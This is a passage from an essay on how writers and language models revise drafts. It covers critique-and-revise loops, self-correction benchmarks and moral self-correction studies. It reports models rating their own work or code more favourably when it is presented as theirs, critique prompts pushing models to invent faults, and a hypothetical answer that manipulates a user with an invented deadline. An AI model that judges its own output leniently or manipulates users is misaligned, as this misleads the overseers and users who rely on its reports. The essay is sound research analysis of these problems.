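A study of 22 children could easily miss a real difference in quality. The extra improvements may also have been too few or too minor to affect the story as a whole. A goal like the one about Mars guarantees a change of substance, whether or not the story needed a new setting. Anthropic's critique request has a similar weakness because it assumes harm.

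In *Evaluating effects of different forms of revision instruction in upper-primary students*, López, Torrance and colleagues (2021) tested whether teaching students to revise adds anything to teaching them to set goals. All 107 pupils, Spanish sixth-graders in six classes, learned to set goals for the effect their text should have on a reader. The researchers then randomly assigned the classes to one of three programmes. Pupils in the first learned a six-step revision strategy, those in the second watched a reader trying to understand a text and suggesting improvements, and those in the third kept practising with goals.

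Pupils in both revision programmes improved more than those who only practised setting goals. The gains were large, lasted at least two months and carried over to a kind of text the pupils had not studied. Since the researchers assigned whole classes, and only six of them, a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the difference. But the result is hard to explain if the pupils' only problem was not knowing what to aim for.

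The pupils who watched a reader struggle did about as well as those who learned the six steps, with no significant difference, so pupils did not necessarily lack a procedure. They may have lacked a clear idea of how a text can fail a reader, which watching one struggle may have given them. If so, skill and task definition are hard to separate, because a writer who knows how readers get lost better understands what revision is for and has a better chance of doing it.

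### Whether small changes are worth making

Isaacs disagrees, at least about beginners, with the view presented so far that surface changes are something students should get past. In her *Romeo and Juliet* study of nineteen ninth-graders, three teachers who did not know which draft was which judged that nearly all the students who revised had improved their letters, though many of the changes were slight.

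Isaacs suggests that a writer who makes a small edit may have thought more about the text than the edit shows. She cites research by Debra Myhill and Susan Jones, who found that adolescent writers can often recognise and explain a problem without being able to fix it. For example, a student might see that a paragraph is confusing but manage only to change a word in it. Researchers who see only the two drafts will record a surface change and may conclude that the student noticed nothing.

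The study cannot show how much the teaching contributed, because no comparable class rewrote the letters without it. The teachers who judged the drafts used no fixed criteria. Students also had to imitate Shakespeare, so wording changes probably mattered more here than in Zhang and Litman's Dante essays.

Verdiel reports that in Bridwell's study, changes to words, clauses and sentences went with higher ratings, but students who made many surface corrections tended to get lower ratings for mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like). Students with poor spelling had more mistakes to correct and probably missed some of them. The corrections themselves are unlikely to have made the spelling worse.

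The number of changes depends on the state of the draft as well as on the reviser, and counting them misses whatever a writer rejects before it reaches the page. Faigley and Witte themselves warned against judging revision by the number of changes. They held that a revision succeeds if it brings the text closer to what the situation demands, which depends on the writer's reason for writing and her familiarity with the subject and the audience. A freshman who makes few changes to an assigned essay might make many to a letter asking for money.

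Isaacs can also welcome a small change, such as a well-chosen word, because a student who chose it thoughtfully is learning to revise better.

### When novices revise the substance

The best-supported way to get novices to make substantive revisions is to give them a definite goal they can carry out. Other conditions, such as time between writing and revising, also seem to help, but the evidence for them is thinner. Isaacs cites Lucile Chanquoy's study of children in the third to fifth grades, who made more changes of meaning when they revised after a delay, although surface changes remained more common. Bridwell's most successful twelfth-graders reread and revised their first drafts before beginning the second, which is also when Tara made her large changes. One of Sommers's experienced writers waited because she was much more in love with a text just after writing it than a day or two later.

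Students may also revise more for readers who matter to them. In the 1970s, Janet Emig studied twelfth-graders and found that they willingly revised reflective pieces meant for themselves or a trusted friend, but not the reports they wrote for teachers. In Isaacs's class, Samuel revised his comic boast after talking to his classmates, and it eventually grew into a paragraph of about 100 words. Two of the three teachers judged his letter significantly improved.

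Peers and teachers can also tell a student what to change. The students in this class responded well to direct, fairly specific questions and suggestions. Those who sought extra comments from the teacher or the volunteer tutors typically revised the most. But these students chose to ask for help, so they may have been keener or more able from the start. In her review of earlier research, Isaacs reports larger improvements when teachers combined methods, such as peer review and their own comments. She also notes a dispute over whether peer review or redrafting alone improves drafts.

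Feedback can limit revision as well as deepen it. Isaacs describes teachers who talk about rethinking an essay but mark only surface errors, and whose students then revise only slightly. Many college students may get little help with revision at all. *Fostering Sustainable Student Revision Practices* (2024) argues that first-year writing courses tend to give revision little attention, leave it until the end of a project or skip it, so students can start their careers without the skill or confidence to revise.

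Even plentiful feedback only slightly improved the letter written by Kate, one of Isaacs's most diligent students. She wrote five drafts, took advice from classmates and a volunteer tutor, and persuaded her teacher to comment twice. Nearly every change she made was small and had been suggested by someone else. All three teachers rated her final letter only slightly stronger than the first, though Isaacs thought its content could have improved a great deal. Kate would have had to find any faults the others missed herself.

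## Finding the fault in one's own draft

Kate's classmates had one advantage over her because they had only the letter to go by, while a writer tends to read the version in her head. Language models also let errors stand in their own answers that they would correct in someone else's, at least when nobody asks them to look again. That isn't an obvious result, since a model works from its own draft as it would from any other text.

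### Own errors and other people's

*Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* (2010) reports two experiments with primary-school children. In the first, pupils from the second to the fifth grade revised passages that the researchers had seeded with errors of meaning and surface errors. The second-graders revised a third of the errors, and the fourth- and fifth-graders revised three-quarters. Errors of meaning were not especially hard for the pupils. In the second experiment, fifth-graders wrote a story for a class anthology, then revised both their own errors and some that the researchers had inserted. They revised a somewhat smaller share of their own errors than of the inserted ones, but still a fairly high share.

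College writers seem to behave similarly. G. A. Hull found that expert writers corrected more errors than novices, but that both groups corrected more in a standard essay than in their own, according to a summary quoted on the blog *Research Archive* (RayS, 2011). The summary gives no error totals, so the standard essay may simply have contained more errors.

Both comparisons have a deeper problem. A writer made the errors in her own draft and let them stand, so they are likely to be of a kind she can't see. A child who believes that "definately" is correct will miss it in anyone's story. But she didn't make or overlook an inserted error, and she may well know the correct form. Pupils could therefore do worse on their own texts either because they wrote them or because the errors in them are harder for them to spot.

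Giving everyone the same text at least ensures that they have the same faults to find. Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, did this with 35 students in their last year of secondary school in Quebec and eight experienced teachers of French. Everyone revised stories of 740 to 800 words in which the researchers had planted problems at three of Faigley and Witte's levels. Participants had up to 70 minutes for each story and did not know that most stories contained only one kind of problem.

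| Level of the problem | Example | Corrected by students | Corrected by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A spelling mistake | 31.5% | 81.2% |
| Meaning-preserving | An ambiguous pronoun | 34.7% | 67.6% |
| Microstructure | A bicycle that is red at the start and blue at the end | 25.0% | 46.9% |

Bridwell, Sommers, and Faigley and Witte had concluded that experts differ from novices mainly in revising at a deeper level. In this study, the teachers corrected more at every level, and their lead was largest on the surface. Vigneau and his co-workers point out that the earlier studies counted changes without asking what the text needed. An expert who spells well has mostly deeper problems left to fix. People can also avoid words they can't spell when they write their own text, but not when they correct someone else's. On this account, the teachers' real advantage was matching the correction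 to the problem.

The students left untouched about nine-tenths of the problems they did not correct, and tried to fix the rest but failed. They may not have noticed the problems they left, but they might also have noticed some and not known how to fix them, like the freshmen who told Sommers that they knew "something larger was wrong". The teachers also left half of the microstructure problems as they were. The researchers scored only the places where they had planted a problem, so they could not tell how often revisers changed sound passages, though they suspect that students may have spent much of their time on them.

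Harder problems lowered the students' correction rate much more than the teachers'. Students corrected 44% of the easy surface and meaning-preserving problems but only 24% of the hard ones, while the teachers' rate fell from 85% to 75%. The obvious explanation is that the students knew less grammar and spelling. Vigneau and colleagues also mention E. J. Bartlett's 1982 suggestion that revisers may have the necessary knowledge but fail to retrieve it.

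Missing knowledge clearly explains some failures. In *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990) had 48 ten-year-olds and 48 adults repair short texts about dolphins, each with six planted errors. They scored each result by its distance from the correct text, which started at 0.50 and would be 0 after a perfect repair. The children whom teachers rated as good writers reduced the distance to 0.13 for a story but only to 0.33 for a description. They had written neither text, so attachment to their own words can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to children knowing how a story should go but not how a description should be organised. A reviser who hasn't learned a standard will have trouble seeing where a text departs from it.

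### The same error in two places

To tell whether people miss an error because they wrote it or because it is hard to spot, a researcher would need to put the same error in a person's own text and in someone else's. This is hard because people may notice that they didn't write the error. With a language model, the researcher can write the error into the model's reply and let the model continue from there.

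*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 open-source models, none trained to reason at length before answering, would correct an error planted in the user's message or in their own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model corrected it to 2 and explained why, but when the same words were in the model's own reply, it ended the reply without correcting them. The test used 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with an error planted in the working, and 448 solutions containing errors that language models had actually made.

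Tsui measured the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reached the right answer despite the error. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from about 28 of the same errors in its own replies. The blind spot was about as large on logic and object-tracking problems. It was smaller but still considerable in two of Anthropic's models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

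This resembles Bartlett's suggestion about writers. The models corrected the same error when it came from the user, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to the examples these models learned to converse from. Most of the examples contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", presumably because people who write example answers leave out their false starts. Models trained to reason at length are exposed to many such words, and several of them tend to begin with "Wait" after an error in their own reply. Most of the leading models of 2026 have this training, so their average blind spot is probably smaller.

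Tests with planted errors may also overstate how much it helps to move an error into the user's message. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, wherever they appeared.

The blind spot measures how rarely models corrected themselves unprompted, because nobody asked them to review anything in the main test. A critique request works more like the added "Wait" and may remove much of the gap. But models can still be biased when asked to judge their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which covers ten leading models, reports that they often rated the same action or piece of code more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own, including when judging whether code was harmful. The effect was strongest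 for work the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. A simple precaution would be to show the model its draft in a new conversation without saying who wrote it.

### When a second look improves the answer

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) showed that when models seemed to find their own reasoning mistakes in early studies, the gains had depended on access to the correct answers. Newer experiments have had more mixed results.

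Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared correction methods on questions of common sense, maths and programming. One was Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own answer and rewrites it. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised the score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so the first attempts scored worse than guessing would, which left unusual room for improvement. On school maths, Self-Refine raised the score from 86.5% to 91.7%, but telling the models to reason step by step, with no draft to review, gave 92.0% on the same problems. Extra thinking could therefore account for the whole gain in maths, whether or not the models found any faults.

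Another method, Reflexion, lowered the average score on five of the six tasks when the models had no outside tools, in one case by almost 19 points. With tools, it raised the score on all six. The average result of "self-correction" therefore depends heavily on which procedures a study includes.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* examines whether the task explains when self-correction helps. It covers five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 2.5 or 3, depending on the task). The researchers gave the models no answer key or tools for the review and told them they could keep their first answer.

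The clearest gains came on satisfiability puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going down the list. Revision removed about 66% of the models' errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini Pro's from 97% to 100%. The review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one, which was not in the first prompt, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

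The researchers also sorted the answers by what happened to them. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as percentages of all answers:

| Task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 6.4 |
| Hard reasoning, short answer | 9.9 | 6.8 | 22.0 | 61.3 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75 | 13.25 | 21.75 | 52.25 |
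| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 78.0 |

On the satisfiability puzzles, none of the five models changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Elsewhere the figure reached 13.25%, in the third row of the table. That understates the damage, because only 35% of those answers were right to begin with, so the model spoiled about 38% of its right answers (b). It corrected about 20% of its wrong ones (r). At those rates, revision would break even only if about 66% of first answers were wrong. Here 65% were wrong, and the score fell from 35% to 34.5%.

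In the exam row, the score rose from 11% to 13.5%, but the change looks more like the model guessing again than finding its mistakes. Of the 22 questions it had answered correctly, it got 17 wrong the second time, and it corrected 22 of its earlier wrong answers. A model that had found its mistakes should have kept more of its correct answers.

Stronger models were better at keeping their correct answers. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Gemini Pro changed only 2.9% of all its answers from right to wrong. It also had less room to improve, since 84% of its first answers were correct, and its score rose by only about one point.

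To test whether ease of checking explains the differences, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily answers to 23 kinds of reasoning question can be verified. The average gain from revision tended to rise with this rating, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation with how much reasoning a question requires was 0.54. Revision improved scores on easily checked tasks such as counting objects (up 10.1 points) and sorting words (up 7.9), but lowered them on tasks that are harder to check, such as recommending films (down 4.3) and spotting sarcasm (down 3.4).

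Gains are only loosely related to how easy the answers are to verify. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came from working out who lives in which house from a set of clues, though the judges rated those answers fairly hard to verify. The correlation was also weaker than the average for every individual model except Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.68), and too weak to distinguish from chance for Mistral Large and Gemini Pro. Scores on word games also rose overall, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at Codenames when it revised its clues.

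None of these tasks tested adherence to a value. The film and sarcasm questions probably come closest, because they depend on taste and tone. Revision lowered the scores on both.

### Recognising a breach of a value

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models recognize normative errors. They gave three small models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size) sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Each model continued the sentence and then revised its continuation over several rounds. In what they call a self-distinguishing task, the researchers picked two versions at random from the same run and asked the model which was less toxic.

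The researchers reasoned that if a model cleans up its text by recognising what is toxic, it should pick the less toxic version at least as often as its revisions reduce toxicity. Seeing the earlier rounds of self-correction helped the models choose, but their accuracy stayed below the share of runs in which toxicity had fallen. The researchers conclude that a model can correct its responses without necessarily recognising which of them are less toxic.

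That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Random guessing between two versions would be right 50% of the time, while the share of runs that improve could be anything, so there is no particular reason for the two figures to match. Many of the pairs were probably also hard to tell apart. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, Mistral-7B's continuations averaged 0.053 without self-correction and 0.043 after intrinsic self-correction. A person who recognises a slur at once might still struggle to choose between two nearly harmless versions.

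The other half of the test used questions like the one about the grandfather and the Uber. The models had to name the group that the story stereotyped, rather than judge their own answers. For four of the six kinds of bias, Mistral-7B did worse at this when its input included the self-correction exchange. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of moral sensitivity. But a model that has just read an instruction not to rely on stereotypes may also be less likely to name any group, even when the question calls for it.

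There is a reasonable case that models recognise breaches of a principle better than they avoid them, and a critique-and-revise loop depends on this. The user's request may lead a model to write a flattering or harmful draft, but when the model reviews that draft, its prompt includes the principle and the request has less influence. Kamoi and colleagues' objection to Constitutional AI supports this view in one respect. If the model wrote harmful drafts because nobody had told it to be harmless, it may still have been able to recognise the harm. Tsui's planted errors show the same gap in arithmetic and logic, where models let through errors they are able to identify.

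The self-distinguishing test doesn't refute this view, because it required small models to make fine comparisons. But it does undermine one easy argument for the view, that a model must have found the toxic part of its draft if the revised answer is less toxic. An instruction to be inoffensive can make the whole text milder, as a nervous editor might tone down every paragraph of an article without knowing which one would offend. Bai and colleagues' observation that first revisions helped even when the critiques were inaccurate supports this explanation.

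I expect recognition to be the easier task when the breach is plain, such as an insult or instructions for breaking into a house. If the breach is subtle, the draft may contain nothing the model recognises as wrong.

### Which principles the text can settle

The principle "give a source for every factual claim" is easier to check than "do not manipulate the user". A reviewer can check the first almost like the clauses in a satisfiability puzzle, by going through the answer sentence by sentence and looking for a source after each claim. People might disagree about whether a sentence states a fact, but rarely about whether a source follows it.

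Manipulation is different because the wording alone may not reveal it. Suppose the scooter answer includes the sentence "The supplier's discount ends on Friday." If this is true and the plan is otherwise sound, the sentence is useful. If the model invented the deadline, the sentence is manipulative. It may also be manipulative if the deadline is real but is included to rush the user into overlooking the council's ban. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know the facts and what the answer leaves out, and perhaps what the sentence was for.

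Most principles fall somewhere between these two, and it helps to ask where the evidence of a breach would be:

| Principle | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Give a source for every factual claim | The answer |
| Do not insult the user | The answer, and sometimes the conversation |
| Point out serious flaws in the user's plan | The answer and the plan |
| Cite only sources that support the claim | The sources themselves |
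| Do not manipulate the user | The facts, the omissions, the purpose and the likely effect on this user |

The scooter plan belongs in the third row. A model can find the fault if it rereads the plan along with its draft, but not if it checks only the draft's tone.

Small differences in wording can move a principle down the table. An answer can satisfy "give a source" with a source that does not exist, and a reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to tell. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, found that 639 participants caught on average 54% of twelve planted errors, which included fabricated citations and faulty arguments. The most successful of the four groups caught 61%. A model without a search tool can check a citation only against the same training that produced it, so a false title that seemed familiar when the model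 wrote it will probably seem familiar again on review.

If the pattern in the puzzles carries over to values, intrinsic self-correction should work best for principles near the top of the table. For those lower down, a reviewer is likely to err in both directions. It may approve smooth manipulation because no single sentence looks wrong, or object to an honest warning because the warning sounds urgent. The concern about young children in the grocery-store critique was a mistake of the second kind.

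Developers can make a vague principle easier to check by replacing it with narrower rules. "Do not manipulate" might become "state the strongest reason against your recommendation" and "mention no deadline that the user has not mentioned". If a model's draft recommended scooters without mentioning a ban on them, the model could check it against both rules using only the conversation, and would probably catch the omission. But a draft can satisfy the rules and still mislead, for example by praising the scooters for five paragraphs and mentioning the ban in the last line.

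## Stating what is wrong with a draft

A reader who senses that something is wrong with the scooter answer still has to work out that it ignores the council's ban. In a critique-and-revise loop, the critique is supposed to identify the problem. But the critique can be wrong about the problem, and the revision can improve the draft without relying on the critique.

### Children who could not explain their choice

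Most of Scardamalia and Bereiter's ninety children chose fitting evaluations from the cards, though the younger ones couldn't give a fitting reason. Becker adds that 74% of the children thought the routine made writing easier, but their revisions usually didn't improve the text. The cards may have made the children look more perceptive than they were, since it is easier to recognise a suitable comment than to think of one. A critique request gives a model similar help by listing the kinds of fault to look for.

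In another experiment, Scardamalia and Bereiter had sixth- and twelfth-graders mark the problems they found in essays, using green if they knew exactly what the problem was and red if they were unsure. The students then chose from thirteen diagnostic cards, such as "Hard to tell what the main point is", and suggested revisions without carrying them out. Becker reports that students diagnosed problems better with this kind of support.

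A student could use the red mark to report a problem without making up an explanation for it. Anthropic's critique request has no equivalent. The model has to give specific ways in which the answer is harmful, even when it can tell only that something is wrong.

### How experts removed problems they had not detected

Writers can also fix a problem without diagnosing it. Becker describes a 1986 study in which Linda Flower, John Hayes and their co-workers compared students, teachers and professional writers. Each participant rewrote a coach's letter to a colleague, about taking part in college sports, as a handout for freshmen. The letter contained planted problems. The expert writers detected only 58% of them, but 91% were gone from their handouts, so at least 33% disappeared without being detected.

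Flower and her co-workers offered two explanations. A writer who finds a problem with the whole text may give it priority and stop looking for smaller ones. Or a writer may find so many problems that rewriting the text is quicker than repairing each one. A new handout won't contain the coach's confusing third sentence, even if the writer never noticed it was confusing.

The researchers called this strategy "detect/rewrite" and contrasted it with "diagnose/revise", in which the writer recognises a problem as a familiar type and picks a suitable remedy. A writer who rewrites can skip the diagnosis, but she has to plan and compose new text, which puts a heavy load on her memory. Novices tended to choose rewriting because it looked easier. The students in this study added many new problems as they rewrote the letter.

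The experts were also better at deciding what to do about a problem. They knew they could ignore it, leave it for later, fix it at once or rewrite everything. Flower and her colleagues compared them to chess masters, who plan better moves than ordinary players without looking further ahead.

Language models produce fluent new text easily, so detect/rewrite may suit them better than it suits students. If so, a model could remove a fault from its draft even when its critique is wrong.

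### Leaving out the critique

In 2022 Bai and colleagues tested whether Constitutional AI needed critiques. They compared revisions written after a critique with revisions the model wrote directly from the draft. They scored both kinds with a preference model trained to predict which of two answers people would find less harmful.

Small models' revisions scored better when a critique came first. For large models, Bai and colleagues report no noticeable difference, although in the caption to their graph they describe the critiqued revisions as always slightly better. The revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. The large models could probably act on that instruction alone, while the small ones may have needed the fault stated explicitly.

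The researchers also read some of the critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

Both kinds of criticism appear in the grocery-store transcript. The first critique is right that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime. It also includes the claim that stealing sweets and gum can harm poorer communities, but doesn't mention the food banks that the revision suggests. According to the third critique, the answer should point out that theft is illegal, but the answer already did.

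A revision can improve a draft even when the stated reason for it is wrong, so a critique is weak evidence of why the text changed. Suppose an answer about a user's scooter plan leaves out a ban that affects it. The only criticism is that the tone is too informal, yet the revision adds a warning about the ban. The criticism came before the improvement but doesn't explain it. The model may have added the warning simply because it reread the plan.

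The experiment doesn't show that models ignore their critiques, though. It compares average scores, and a model might follow a critique when it has one and score just as well without one. In the fourth round of the grocery-store transcript, the revision did follow the bad critique about young children.

The result is also limited to fairly plain harms, in answers to prompts written to elicit them. Bai and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help models uncover subtler harms. Some indirect evidence comes from a test in which models were asked to choose the better answer in each of 438 pairs. Larger models chose significantly better when they wrote out their reasoning first, so stating reasons may help a large model judge an answer even when it doesn't help the model rewrite one.

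These models are also far weaker than those of 2026, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

### Hints from models that know the right answer

A model can fail to diagnose its mistake even when it is given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this with eight small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, logic and common-sense questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they showed it its reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct one, and asked it to write a hint that would have helped it get the question right. A program rejected hints that contained the answer, and after three failed attempts it masked the answer instead. The model then tried the question again with its hint.

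Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so retrying could not lower their accuracy. If half of a model's first answers were wrong, a gain of 4.4 points would mean that it corrected about 9% of those wrong answers. Some of the corrections were probably luck, because the models' output was partly random and a second try without a hint would also have fixed some answers.

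Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read the hints and found that many were too general, contradicted themselves or had no real content. On a given set of questions, models with longer hints tended to gain less. Harder questions might produce both longer hints and more failures, so the researchers compared 100 examples of similar difficulty. Short, specific hints still led to correct answers, while longer ones were mostly noisy and unsuccessful. Many of the long hints repeated themselves or continued the text of the question as if it were unfinished.

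A comparison of the vocabulary in useful and useless hints found little difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the most common keywords included "total cost" and "hockey player", which identify the topic of the question but not whether the hint was right. A hint to add the delivery charge and a hint to subtract it might have the same keywords.

The researchers argue that a model that can't explain its mistake when given the right answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. This is reasonable, but the test measures more than diagnosis. A model might write a correct hint and then be unable to use it, just as a student might know that her paragraph lacks evidence but have none to add. The study also provides little evidence about the larger models that most people use, and none of its questions involved violating a value.

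### Correcting a biased answer without recognising the bias

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, did study values, using questions like the one about the grandfather and the Uber. In one, Mark and Margaret see a small child crying alone in a playground, and the model has to say who lacks empathy. The researchers use "self-correction" to mean only adding an instruction to give an unbiased answer, not revising a draft. To test whether the model could identify bias, they put a biased answer into the story and asked a yes-or-no question about whether the text stereotyped a particular group.

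When a model answered a question correctly after the instruction, it also got the diagnosis right 67% of the time for gender, 65% for age and 63% for nationality. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, guessing would be right about half the time, and a model that recognised the stereotype in only a third of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 67%.

A model can answer such questions well by following a simple rule, without detecting any problem. The stories never contain enough information to choose a person, so a model that answers "not answerable" whenever someone mentions bias will always be right. A model that adds "check the local rules first" to every business plan would also improve its scooter answer without detecting the ban.

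Liu and colleagues then trained small models on short passages to find out which parts helped the models correct their answers. A full passage described a situation, stated that a stereotype was present and recommended an action, such as treating men and women equally. Leaving out the statement about the stereotype gave the best or joint best result in nine of ten tests, though some of the gains were less than a percentage point. Leaving out the action lowered the scores.

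A longer statement about the stereotype did more harm. One example explains over several sentences how people came to associate women with secretarial work. After training on passages with statements like this, the smallest model scored 70.2% on gender questions, down from 83.8% before any training. The researchers conclude that models can correct themselves without being aware of stereotypes, and that trying to make them more aware may backfire.

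The statement in this example is a poor diagnosis. It explains where a stereotype comes from and repeats the stereotype several times, which may strengthen the association that the training was meant to weaken. A useful diagnosis would be that the story doesn't say which person was the secretary.

The researchers also checked whether models that had learned to correct their answers became better at diagnosis. The models' diagnosis scores rose in five of ten tests and fell in the other five. Two of the falls mean little because they were small and came from a model that had scored close to chance from the start. The slightly larger model's results are more informative. Its score fell from 63% to 54% for nationality but rose from 61% to 79% for social class. Learning to give the right answer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns to recognise what was wrong with the wrong one.

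### When the revision does follow the diagnosis

All four of these researchers also worked on a study that suggests the opposite. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Errors*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to diagnose a reply before correcting it. They used two kinds of diagnosis. In the simpler one, the model looks for offensive words. In the more demanding one, it identifies the actions the reply mentions or implies, what their consequences would be and which moral values are involved, and judges whether the reply is acceptable. The model then uses these findings to decide what to change.

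On questions that invite a gender stereotype, a three-billion-parameter model gave an unbiased answer 62.5% of the time when researchers simply asked it to revise. Training it on corrected replies, with no diagnosis, raised this to 77.0%. Training it with the more demanding diagnosis raised it to 90.9%, even though the training examples came from a different kind of task.

The advantage did not extend to replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The same model corrected 88.3% of these replies whether or not its training had included the demanding diagnosis. Combining both kinds of diagnosis raised the figure only to 90.5%.

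To test whether the diagnoses contained useful information, Chen and colleagues gave them to models without this training. One of these, Mistral-7B, gave unbiased answers to 89.8% of the gender questions with the demanding diagnoses, but only 61.1% with the simpler ones. This makes sense, since a search for offensive words finds nothing in the answer "It is Thomas" to a question about who is good at maths. But the judge model accepted any answer saying the story doesn't settle the question, so a diagnosis could succeed merely by making Mistral-7B more cautious.

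The researchers also replaced the harmful actions or words identified in the model's diagnoses with random ones, then measured how closely the revised reply resembled the original harmful content. Similarity, where 1 is the closest match, rose from 0.66 to 0.72 for the demanding diagnosis and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the simpler one. Revisions apparently kept more of the harmful content when the diagnosis didn't identify it.

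This is better evidence about the role of a critique than a comparison of drafts and revisions, because the researchers changed the critique and measured the effect on the revision. The differences are modest, though, and similarity scores are a crude measure of whether harmful content remains. The models had also learned from examples in which the correction used the diagnosis, and a model without such training might rely on its critique much less.

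The two studies are compatible. A model can learn to correct an answer without a diagnosis, especially when one safe answer is always right. It can also learn to rely on a diagnosis, which seems to help most when the fault isn't visible in the wording.

### Prompts that demand a fault

A critique can also be wrong because the prompt rules out a correct one. Suppose someone tells a model to name exactly three flaws in the scooter answer, which has only one serious flaw. The model has to come up with two more. It might add a mostly harmless complaint that the answer is too long and a false claim that $6 a ride won't cover costs, which would lead to the harmful advice to charge $9. If the answer had five serious flaws, the same prompt would make the model leave out two.

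The problem is much larger when most drafts contain no breaches. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one breach each and the rest contain none, a critic that must name three breaches per draft will make 3,000 criticisms. At most 100 of them can be correct, so even an excellent critic would be wrong about 97% of the time.

Anthropic's request also presupposes a fault, though it sets no number. Writing a fault down may also make the model more certain of it. In a later stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model reason in writing before it chose the less harmful of two answers. The model usually committed to one answer in its reasoning and gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better results when they kept the probabilities between 40% and 60%. A model that has just written that $6 is too low may be similarly committed to raising the price.

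The obvious remedy is to let the model reply "no change needed". When it does, the program running the loop has to stop and keep the draft.

A model that is allowed to approve a draft may approve a bad one. Sommers's students did not revise essays that had come easily to them, and models often judge their own work too favourably. Allowing approval should therefore lower both the repair rate and the share of sound drafts that the loop spoils.

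Suppose a prompt that requires the model to name a fault fixes 70% of drafts that violate the principle and introduces a violation into 10% of those that don't, while a prompt that lets the model say nothing is wrong fixes 60% and introduces a violation into 2%. If 100 of 1,000 drafts violate the principle, 120 will violate it after revision with the first prompt, more than before, and 58 with the second. If 900 violate it, 280 will after revision with the first prompt and 362 with the second. At these rates, the first prompt is better only when more than about 44% of the original drafts contain a violation.

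Anthropic's request was therefore reasonable for prompts written to elicit harm, at least in the first round. By the second round, many answers were already harmless. The same request would be a poor choice for a chatbot's everyday answers.

A prompt could also give the model something like Scardamalia and Bereiter's red mark, so that it can report a possible problem without inventing a diagnosis. The program could then send the draft to a person or another model instead of asking for a revision. Requiring every criticism to quote the passage at fault and the principle it breaks would also help. For an omission, the model could quote the part of the user's message that the answer didn't address, such as the line in the scooter plan about the ban. The $9 critique could still quote the price and the cost, but anyone who compared the two figures would see that the critique was wrong.

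### Using critiques for audit

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments, even though large models hardly needed them, because they thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The critiques were often inaccurate, so someone auditing the loop can't rely on them as an account of that reasoning. They can still be useful to her because they contain claims about the draft that she can check.

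For example, the complaint about young children is a bad criticism of the grocery-store answer, but a developer can infer from it that something in the prompt may be making the model critique the answer for the wrong audience. She can check whether the principle drawn for that round mentions children and, if it does, reword it. With only the draft and the revision, she would see that the statement about illegality had disappeared but wouldn't know where to look for the cause.

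Anthropic's procedure produced roughly 730,000 critiques, too many to read, so an auditor would have to take a sample and record whether each criticism was true of the draft and whether the revision acted on it. A high rate of false criticisms would suggest that the prompt pushes the model to invent faults. If the revisions also act on the false criticisms, the loop is probably changing drafts to fix faults that do not exist. True criticisms that the revisions ignore would point to a problem with the revision step.

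The audit will mislead her if she reads the critiques without the drafts, because an invented fault can sound as convincing as a real one. The audit also can't show what caused a particular change. To find that out, she would have to alter the critique and rerun the revision, several times if the model's output varies. If she replaces a critique about the ban with a complaint about tone and the revisions still warn the user about the ban, the original critique wasn't necessary to produce the warning.

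## Rewriting the draft

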